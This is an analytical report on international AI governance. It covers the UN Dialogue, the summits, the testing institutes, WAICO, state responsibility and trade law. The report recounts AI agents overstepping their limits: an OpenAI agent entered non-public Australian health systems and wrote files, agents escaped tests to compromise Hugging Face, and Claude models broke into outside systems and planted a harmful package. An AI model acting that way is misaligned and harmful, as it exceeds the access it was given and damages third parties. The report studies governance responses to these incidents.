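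The panel also found that safety checks depend mostly on what developers choose to reveal, and that nobody has an established way to monitor AI agents working together. These findings matter for any future channel for reporting incidents, because governments can't report incidents that their own companies are unable to trace.

The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Bengio still came close to making one when he told governments that they needed to "wake up".

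### What governments asked for

More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates alongside China, was clearest about this. In the group's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The group asked for permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary funding, practical partnerships and better coordination among UN agencies. It endorsed safe and secure AI in one sentence but didn't mention attacks, runaway systems or war. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, also put development first in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence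 Governance* (2026), and warned against leaving decisions to "a handful of large economies".

China asked for much the same things and presented itself as a helpful supplier. Its industry minister offered open-source models and training to poorer countries and called the UN the primary channel for AI governance. Ambassador Jia Guide defines digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

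Zambia, speaking for a group on AI capacity-building that it leads with China, urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. Its ambassador named no country, but American chip controls were very likely the target. The ambassador also proposed that countries share risk assessments and safety-test data, one of the more useful security proposals of the meeting.

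The EU wanted an independent scientific basis for policy. It was also more specific about security than the other big participants. Its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses, and calls for "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". But the EU didn't propose who should share what with whom.

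The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level". They mention no American request to the UN, which one would expect from a government that doesn't want the UN to govern AI.

Several smaller states made bolder proposals. Georgia's president called for an international legal architecture to prevent geopolitical chaos and existential risks. Cambodia wanted countries to exchange information on new AI capabilities and cooperate on monitoring incidents. In the safety session, Costa Rica's technology minister proposed that countries agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. A hospital in Costa Rica and a regulator in Estonia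 could then at least describe the same failure in the same way.

Some speakers discussed military AI even though the Dialogue excluded it. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, wanted binding rules on AI in warfare if voluntary principles failed. Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but said that "AI does not respect that line" and called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

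Little of this reached the conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of them concerns peace and security or cross-border incidents. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis of the statements written by three lawyers, also finds "very little" about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace. It judges wider access to the technology to be the theme most likely to produce commitments.

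### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began with a much narrower subject. In November 2023 Britain invited the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park to discuss the most advanced models. In a joint declaration, they recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It was the first text of that kind that the United States and China had both signed.

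The summits have no charter, permanent staff or fixed membership. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, so security received less attention when the hosts changed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave more time to investment and public benefits. China signed the closing statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain did not.

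India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, with an emphasis on what AI could do for development. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He objected to bureaucracies and centralised control. Like the earlier summits, the New Delhi summit had no power to bind governments.

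The most lasting product of the series is probably the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. The governments at Bletchley asked for it, and it describes risks from cyberattacks to loss of control in more detail than a UN panel can in six weeks of writing. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion saw it and the UN panel's report converging on similar risks. That is encouraging, but the two reports are not entirely independent, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the panel that produced the other.

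### The testing institutes

The network of government testing institutes also came out of the summits. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ten members, not including China, launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

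The institutes' scientists run the same tests on the same models and compare their results. In their first joint exercise, they tested an open model from Meta for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. By 2025 they were testing whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and how well the agents handled hacking tasks.

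This work is modest, but common methods remove one obstacle to consultation. If an American institute and a Japanese one get different results for a model's hacking ability because they tested it differently, their governments will disagree about how dangerous it is before they begin to discuss what to do.

The network can't demand access to a model, though. For access, each institute depends on national law or on voluntary agreements like those the American institute has with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In December 2025 the members replaced the word "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation", probably in part to make it easier for the United States to stay.

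Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-chaired the safety session in Geneva, wanted to link the UN panel to the network. China's absence from the network is an obstacle. That same week, a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative for pooling tests and benchmarks and invited organisations worldwide to join. Two sets of tests would be better than none, but Washington and Beijing might each give little weight to the other's results.

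### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). No Western government signed. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

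WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". That could cover almost any civilian security risk, but the published summaries of the agreement don't mention incident reports, inspections or a procedure for disputes. China has emphasized access to technology. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South.

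The headline is slightly premature, because countries usually have to ratify an agreement like this before it takes effect, and neither Xinhua report gives a date for the organisation to start work. So far it has a signed text, a headquarters city and a lot of publicity. Participants in the Brookings discussion called it more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with AsiaOne's count of ten.

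Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a natural development of an earlier Chinese initiative. His presence helps China's claim that WAICO supports the UN. WAICO would rival the UN on security only if its members began agreeing safety standards in Shanghai and presenting them to the UN as already settled, and there is no sign of that yet.

### The Security Council

The Security Council can discuss military uses of AI. It debated AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, under British, American and South Korean presidencies respectively. Members discussed autonomous weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, but adopted no resolution at any of the meetings.

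The United States changed its attitude between the last two Council debates. The American secretary of state chaired the first, in December 2024. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes American opposition at the second, in September 2025, the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue.

The Security Council can impose sanctions and give orders that bind every UN member, which no other body in this section can do. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. The Council could in theory order a small country to shut down a dangerous data centre, but it could not order either of those two countries to do so against its will.

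The veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions, so nine members can put AI on the agenda even if a permanent member objects. The Charter also limits the veto by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement. Permanent members have rarely respected this rule, and it doesn't cover binding measures. If Australia had brought the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its health statistics to the Council, it could have hoped for a public discussion and perhaps some embarrassment for the US government.

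### Is the Dialogue only talk?

Much of the evidence so far supports the critics. Two days of short speeches did not lead to an incident form or a contact list, or to a decision to write either. Hardly any government would dispute the main recorded conclusions. Some experts at the Brookings discussion found the debate abstract and the way forward unclear.

Supporters reply that governments need an agreed account of the facts before they can negotiate, and that the panel provides one. This argument has some merit. The panel's members come from rich and poor countries, and several work in industry, yet they agreed that agents are hard to control and that safety tests are unreliable. A diplomat from Kenya or Peru can now cite these findings without relying on an American company or a Chinese ministry.

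But governments drew different conclusions from the same report. The G77 welcomed it as scientific confirmation of what developing countries had been saying about the concentration of computing power, and passed over the security findings. Spain's minister read it as a warning about cyber and biological risks. Each government seems to have found better support for the priorities it already had. Shared evidence may have more effect over several years, as it did with climate science, but governments also agreed on that evidence for a long time while doing little.

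The panel's independence will matter a great deal here, and it is open to question. While presenting one group's findings, the Chinese member Song Haitao said that China's cooperation with the UN had empowered developing countries, which sounded more like a government speech than a research result. One remark does not discredit the report, but American officials who already dislike the panel will notice remarks like it.

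The better argument for the Dialogue is that it includes countries left out of other forums. The panel estimated that 118 countries have no meaningful role in the main international discussions of AI governance. Botswana, for example, has no incident channel with Washington and no institute in the testing network. If an American or Chinese AI agent disrupted its payment system, the Dialogue would be one of the few places where it could at least describe the damage in front of both governments.

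A seat at the Dialogue is less useful if the speaker has three minutes and nobody has to answer. It still has some value because small states can together form a majority in the General Assembly, and the Dialogue lets them find out who agrees with them. Cambodia and Costa Rica, for instance, made closely related requests on incident reporting. The common understandings due in 2027 will be a reasonable test of the Dialogue. If they include compatible incident reports, it will have produced a practical result that the larger powers did not propose in Geneva.

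### How states choose a venue

Political scientists call it forum shopping when a government takes an issue to the body most likely to give it the answer it wants. The government looks at who takes part, how they make decisions and what they may discuss.

| Venue | United States | China | Military AI | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Took part at working level | Sent a minister | Excluded | None |
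| AI summits | Has attended | Has attended | Up to the host | None |
| Testing institutes | Founding member | Outside | Not their task | None |
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Not in its published aims | Unclear |
| Security Council | Member with a veto | Member with a veto | Allowed | Yes, unless a permanent member objects |

China does well in large UN meetings because many developing countries want what it offers, and because debates about access to technology make American export controls look bad. China gives up little by calling the UN the main channel, since the Dialogue can't discuss the Chinese army or order a Chinese company to do anything. WAICO gives China a second venue, where it is the host and the United States is absent.

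The United States prefers small groups and direct talks, where it can trade access to chips and models for cooperation. Its main venue is Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, also fits this preference. At the G7's June summit in France, a much smaller gathering than the Geneva meeting, leaders and AI executives discussed matters such as incident sharing and supply-chain security.

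These preferences depend on the government of the day. The Biden administration did not object to the UN as a venue for AI when the United States was drafting the text. In March 2024 it took its own resolution on safe and trustworthy AI to the General Assembly, which adopted it by consensus. China followed in July with a resolution on capacity-building.

Countries between the American and Chinese camps often take part in more than one initiative. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue and also joined Pax Silica. According to Tanner and colleagues, many of the American group's members want reassurance that they will keep access to advanced American models. A member that also buys cheap Chinese models has good reason to maintain good relations with both suppliers.

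Having many venues helps governments avoid unwelcome questions. A government can call a military matter unsuitable for the Dialogue, veto it in the Security Council and point out that the testing institutes only do measurement. It can also wait for a friendlier host. The next Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Switzerland opens the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 June, so a government that dislikes the common understandings will soon have another chance to shape a text.

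## When an AI agent harms another country

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. It did little damage, but the case is unusually well documented because the Australian parliament has since received almost a hundred pages of officials' emails and text messages about it. Australia complained to the company and began rewriting its laws. It could also have complained to the United States, where OpenAI is headquartered, but every way of doing so had an obstacle.

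### Who was harmed and who was told

OpenAI researchers asked an internal model to study public spending on medicine, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York. The model entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, though it was already early morning on 19 June in Australia, according to the tabled documents reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

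| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the government's cyber security centre |
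| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises publicly |
| 10 November | The government publishes 18 recommendations |

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know about it. The company then took at least 29 days to send an email, and the Australian bureaucracy took nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours.

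The harm was small. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had seen only aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). But the agent had also written files to the agency's server. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and Reuters, reports that the agent also got into three other systems.

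Other intrusions became public before Australia learned of its own. On 21 July OpenAI reported that its agents had compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*. Three days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice about the attack for Australian businesses and government bodies. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had already gained access to an Australian government website. Hugging Face is an American company, so no foreign government had an obvious claim, although people worldwide store their work there.

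Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The owners of those systems were the immediate victims. In one case a model also put a harmful package into a public software library, where strangers could have installed it. Anthropic published its findings in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. No treaty obliged Anthropic to tell a foreign government anything, so the timing of its disclosures was largely up to the company.

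### Asking Washington directly

Albanese does not seem to have given much priority to direct talks with Washington. In his opening statement in New York, he described a call to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, a taskforce of Australian agencies, a referral to a parliamentary committee and a request for advice on whether to involve the police. He did not mention any protest to the American government.

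Donald Trump had just rejected calls for countries to rein in AI together, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see'*. Albanese publicly disagreed. In his own speech to the General Assembly, he urged countries to work together on AI and said the UN's mission could not be left to the great powers alone (Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026)).

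Australia does have a treaty, the ANZUS pact of 1951, under which the parties consult whenever one of them thinks any party's security is threatened in the Pacific. In 2011 the American and Australian governments declared that they would also consult after a cyber attack that threatened either country's security. A breach of a few files of medical statistics falls well short of that, and invoking a defence pact over it would have looked disproportionate. A breach of the power grid would be different, even if it began as an accident in a Californian laboratory.

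OpenAI could apologise and promise to do better, but only the US federal government could require every American developer to warn foreign victims quickly. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report certain critical incidents, but the reports go to a state office rather than to the Australian government. The law covers loss of control mainly when someone is hurt. The US agreed in September to set up an incident channel with China. Australia, as a close ally, can already contact US officials, but they may know no more about an incident than the Australian government does.

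### The UN's cyber norms and contact directory

In December 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed eleven voluntary norms, written by a group of government experts, for how states should behave in cyberspace. The norms fall roughly into things states should do and things they should refrain from.

States should:

- cooperate to make information technology more secure
- consider all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident
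- help each other pursue criminals and terrorists
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack
- keep supply chains secure
- encourage people to report flaws responsibly and share the remedies

States should not:

- knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts
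- damage critical infrastructure on purpose
- attack another country's emergency response teams

The experts had hackers and spies in mind. Several of the norms apply only to malicious or deliberate acts, and OpenAI has said that the Medicare breach was unintentional. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that Australia's own procedures worked well for malicious activity but were not designed for an incident like this one.

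The norm on territory is still useful to Australia. In 2021 another group of UN experts explained how it should work. The victim should notify the state the activity comes from, and that state should acknowledge the message and make reasonable efforts to help find out what happened. Acknowledging the message does not mean accepting the accusation. The experts added that a country is not responsible merely because an incident came from its territory, and that they did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks.

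Australia would also know where to send the notice. In May 2024 the UN opened a directory in which each participating government names a diplomat and a technical expert whom others can contact about a serious cyber incident. More than a hundred states have joined. UN staff send test messages to see whether the contacts reply. The United States and China have not announced such tests for their own channel. But the directory only helps governments reach each other, and the US contact can reply that the matter concerns a private company, or not reply at all.

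A UN working group on cyber security, open to all member states, met for the last time in July 2025 and agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. States planned an organisational session for March 2026 and the first full plenary for July 2026. Further plenaries are to follow every year, with smaller groups working on particular problems. Australia could describe the Medicare case there and propose that the norms cover accidents by AI agents. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so the United States could block the proposal. It also has no power to investigate an incident or say who caused it, and governments have for years resisted giving the UN that job.

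### When a company's act counts as a state's

A legal claim would have to start with the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. Courts treat most of their main rules as customary law, although the Articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct counts as the state's own and breaches one of its international obligations, so Australia would have to show both.

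What a private company does is normally its own affair, even if it has its headquarters and pays its taxes in the state concerned. The articles make a few exceptions:

- Article 5 covers a company that the law allows to exercise public power, such as a security firm running a prison.
- Article 8 covers people or groups who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

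None of these fits OpenAI in June. Its research team was studying medical spending for its own purposes, and nobody has produced evidence that an American official asked it to. OpenAI sells services to the Pentagon, but a contract for one job doesn't make the government responsible for everything else the supplier does.

The International Court of Justice set a high bar for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The US government had financed, trained and armed the Contras, a rebel army fighting the Nicaraguan government. But the Court did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because it found no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed them. By that standard, taxing and loosely regulating a software company would not make the company's acts those of the state.

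It is easier to imagine a state adopting an agent's act afterward. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court treated the initial seizure as the act of private individuals. The occupation became an act of Iran once its leaders endorsed it and kept the hostages. An American president might similarly adopt an agent's break-in by praising it and ordering the company to hand over the stolen files, but saying nothing would not be enough.

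The answer would be quite different if a government had been running the agent. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its officials' actions even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The articles do not mention software, but even the most autonomous agent runs because an official decided to switch it on. An intelligence service whose agent entered a hospital's systems could therefore hardly escape responsibility by arguing that nobody had told it to go there.

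Even if the Medicare breach had been attributable to the United States, Australia would have to show that it broke a rule of international law. France holds that another state violates French sovereignty by penetrating French computer systems. Britain has said since 2018 that no specific rule of that kind exists for cyberspace, and asks instead whether a state was coerced in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Reading medical statistics coerces nobody, so on the British view the breach might not have broken international law even if American spies had carried it out.

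### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. The claimant then doesn't have to show that the company's conduct counts as the state's, because the wrong is the government's inaction. The standard is due diligence, the care a reasonable government would take in the circumstances.

The closest earlier case to OpenAI's involved a private smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and took responsibility for any damage. The arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, on top of an earlier payment of $350,000. In 1941 they held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another, when the harm is serious and proved by clear and convincing evidence. They also set rules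 for the smelter's future operation, which few international tribunals have done for a private factory.

The International Court stated the duty more broadly in 1949, in its first case, saying that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines. But because Albania kept a close watch on the strait, the Court found that it must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships.

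Australia would struggle to show that the United States acted "knowingly". OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach until August, and nothing published shows that the American government knew before then. After the Hugging Face report of 21 July, Washington knew that the company's agents could escape from a test. That might matter if Australia complained about a later intrusion, but this breach happened in June. The harm was also much less serious than sailors' deaths or ruined crops.

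Governments disagree about whether the duty applies in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands treat it as binding there. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, Israel has expressed doubts, and the United States has not accepted it as law. Under the UN norm on territory, states only "should" comply. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows about the act and can stop it. This would help Australia only if it could show that the US government knew about the act.

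Those who favour a binding duty point out that the Court has never confined it to mines or water, and see no reason to exempt harm done over computer networks. Sceptics answer that a government cannot watch every laptop the way it can find a smelter, and would have to spy on its own people to try. Poorer states also worry that others will blame them for attacks that only pass through their networks. Due diligence requires only reasonable efforts, so these objections may support a modest duty better than they support having none.

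The worry about surveillance is weaker for the most capable AI agents. A handful of companies build them, and the American government knows who they are. It could require these companies to log what their agents do and report escapes, without reading anyone's private messages. Applying the same duty to people who run open-weight models on their own computers would be much harder.

The UN directory could be useful here even if the country sending a message expects no answer, because the message puts the other government on notice. Suppose an American agent is still probing Australian hospitals, and Australia sends the United States the agent's addresses through the directory. The United States can no longer say that it didn't know. If it then does nothing for a week, Australia has a far better claim than it had in June.

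### The International Court of Justice

Australia and Britain accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, with some reservations, but the United States, China, Russia and France do not. Australia would therefore need American consent to this case, or a treaty that covers it.

The most obvious treaty is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which both countries have joined. It requires them to outlaw unauthorised access to computers and to help each other collect evidence, so Australian police could use it to ask for OpenAI's records. Disputes about the convention itself are to be settled by negotiation or any other peaceful means, including the Court, "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned", so Australia would still need Washington's consent to go to the Court. A newer UN convention on cybercrime lets a state take a dispute to the Court if negotiation and arbitration fail, unless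 either side has opted out. But the United States did not sign that convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

Albania consented to the Corfu Channel case in a letter it sent after the Security Council recommended that Albania and Britain take their dispute to the International Court of Justice. It later tried to withdraw, but the Court ruled that the letter was binding. Britain won, but Albania refused to pay the damages until the 1990s. The United States likewise resisted the judgment after losing to Nicaragua, vetoing a Security Council resolution that called for compliance.

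A judgment would also have given Australia little. Under the 2001 articles, a state that has suffered no financial loss can usually expect only "satisfaction", which means an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or an apology. OpenAI apologised within a week of Albanese's announcement. Cleaning up the servers would probably have cost less than the legal fees.

Australia could seek a general ruling without American consent, because the UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion by majority vote. It requested one on climate change in 2023, after a campaign by Vanuatu, and the Court answered in July 2025 that states must exercise due diligence over emissions by private companies as well as their own. An opinion on AI could settle whether a similar duty covers a developer's agents. It would not bind the United States, and if it took more than two years, as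 the climate opinion did, AI agents would have changed greatly by the time it was issued. A cautious or divided opinion could also weaken the position of states that already treat the duty as law. Still, American courts and regulators could cite the opinion, as could any government that later complained to Washington.

### What Australia got without an international case

OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further breaches, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry. Albanese had already told Altman directly that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach. An American ambassador could have passed on the complaint but had no power to change the company's procedures.

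Six weeks later the government said it would create an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. Developers would have to report incidents quickly, manage serious risks and allow independent checks of their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. It says it has accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, but the recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory rule with deadlines, so the details could still change a good deal.

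OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over Medicare, according to the reporting that Bot Mutiny summarises. When journalists asked whether this was because the company had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly. Computer crime laws generally punish people who intend to enter a system without permission, and it's hard to find such a person here, because the researchers wanted spending figures and software cannot be prosecuted. The Budapest Convention has the same weakness, since it makes a company liable for lax supervision only when a human under its authority commits the offence.

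The review suggests closing this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that conduct. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. The proposed offence closely resembles due diligence between states, with the company in place of the government, but it would not depend on what Washington knew. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants to go further and make the people in charge criminally liable, because he thinks these companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

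Heavy penalties could, though, give developers less reason to search old logs for trouble. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by checking its own records, and Australia might never have heard of it if the company had kept quiet. The review therefore also asks the government to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, like those that already limit how Australian regulators can use what hacking victims tell the cyber security agencies. Unlike a hacking victim, however, the company making the disclosure in this case also caused the harm. A sensible law would probably protect the contents of a prompt report but punish late reporting.

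This approach works for Australia because OpenAI wants to do business there. PM&C recommends encouraging AI companies to open research and safety offices there, partly to increase the government's leverage over them. A country with few paying subscribers can pass the same law, but AI companies may ignore it. Its best hope may be that companies apply Australian or European reporting rules everywhere because a single procedure is simpler to follow.

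Even Australia's leverage is limited to its own market. The new regulator could fine OpenAI for not reporting, but it could not enter an American laboratory or make American intelligence agencies share what they know. The review calls for both domestic penalties and international cooperation to strengthen standards and oversight.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Australia eventually received a direct warning because an agent had entered a particular Australian computer. A different kind of danger became public on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, hospitals and governments in almost every country depend on that cryptography, so nearly every state could be a victim.

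The companies told the American government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods that should also resist quantum computers. Britain was the next government known to have been told. The Americans briefed its cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Everyone else received only the public statement, which doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods.

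The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards. They have a good reason for withholding the rest. If they explained the method to 193 governments, it would leak, and criminals could use it before most banks had changed their software. A country can also start replacing its encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, because the new standards are public.

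A government needs to know which systems to upgrade first, because replacing encryption across all of them takes years. A ministry with forty ageing systems and two engineers cannot replace them all at once. An official in London may know which ten matter most, while one in Nairobi has to guess. Other governments may also wonder what the Americans and British are doing with this knowledge in the meantime, because both have intelligence agencies that read foreign communications. Nothing published suggests that either is exploiting the weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check.

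No binding duty clearly covers these governments. The UN norm on reporting flaws encourages states to share remedies, and the United States can say it did so by recommending the new standards. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania had to warn ships about mines in its own waters. A weakness in an algorithm isn't in any state's territory, and the United States did not create this one. A lawyer could argue that a state that knows of a grave danger to others must warn them wherever the danger lies, but the Court has never held this.

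National and regional rules don't fill the gap either. Since September 2026 the European Union has required manufacturers to report flaws in their own products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting them. Anthropic and OpenAI do not make the world's encryption, and they have reported no attacks. China's rules largely forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw in a product from describing it to foreigners other than the product's maker. If a Chinese company had found a similar weakness in widely used software, the Chinese government would probably have heard first, and the US government might have had to work it out from a press release.

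No existing body has the job of deciding who should hear about such a discovery, or in what order. The Security Council could discuss it, but no state has done anything wrong. The Global Mechanism could discuss how to handle future discoveries, if nobody objects. The UN's contact directory is probably the most practical tool for the present case, because a warning sent through it would reach a technical expert in more than a hundred governments within a day. Washington could use it to list the kinds of system to replace first, without revealing the mathematics. However, some recipients would be rivals, and their codebreakers would learn where to look from even a short list.

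## Chips, copied models and the trade courts

China can bring a case against the United States at the World Trade Organization (WTO) without American consent, because both countries accepted the WTO's dispute procedure when they joined. It would need that consent at the International Court of Justice. In December 2022, China used the WTO procedure to challenge American controls on AI chips. Four years later, no panel has heard the case, because China has apparently never requested one.

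### China's complaint about chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China responded on 12 December by requesting consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO case. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so neither Nvidia, which lost sales, nor a Chinese laboratory that lost its supply could have brought one.

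The case is known as DS615. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) summarises China's claims on its page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*. The main claims rest on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's treaty on goods, which forbids members to restrict exports through bans or licences and requires them to treat all other members alike. A licence requirement aimed at China seems to breach both rules, so the case depends almost entirely on whether the United States can plead national security.

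Kanth (2022) set out the early deadlines in *Trade*. The United States had 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin talks. If the talks have failed after 60 days, the complaining country can ask for a panel, usually three trade specialists who act as judges. The accused country can delay the panel once. At the next meeting, the members set it up unless they all object, including the country that asked for it. Under this rule, which reverses the consensus rule of the Geneva weapons talks, the United States could not have blocked a panel on chips.

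In reply, USTR spokesman Adam Hodge said the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). The United States was still willing to talk. Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its chip industry's 26 percent share of global revenue, and the American ambassador to the WTO agreed in a letter on 9 February 2023. In the same letter, Pagán (2023) maintained that WTO dispute settlement could neither review nor resolve national security issues.

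The 60 days ran out the next day. WTO consultations are confidential, and neither government has published an account of this one. In January 2026 USTR still listed the case as "pending", with no panel. China has also raised chips in other WTO meetings, where members can complain but no one rules on the complaints. In April 2023 it asked the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to confirm that they had agreed to limit chip exports to China and, if so, to notify the WTO (Taipei Times, 2023).

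Beijing has not explained why it stopped there. It has taken other cases against the United States to a ruling, so a general reluctance to litigate can't be the reason. It may have concluded that the United States would ignore a ruling. China also restricts exports of rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and a strict ruling on chips could be used to challenge those controls. A request for consultations doesn't expire, so China loses little by waiting.

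### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT is a security exception. It lets a member depart from its treaty duties to take "action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, or to the arms trade and trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

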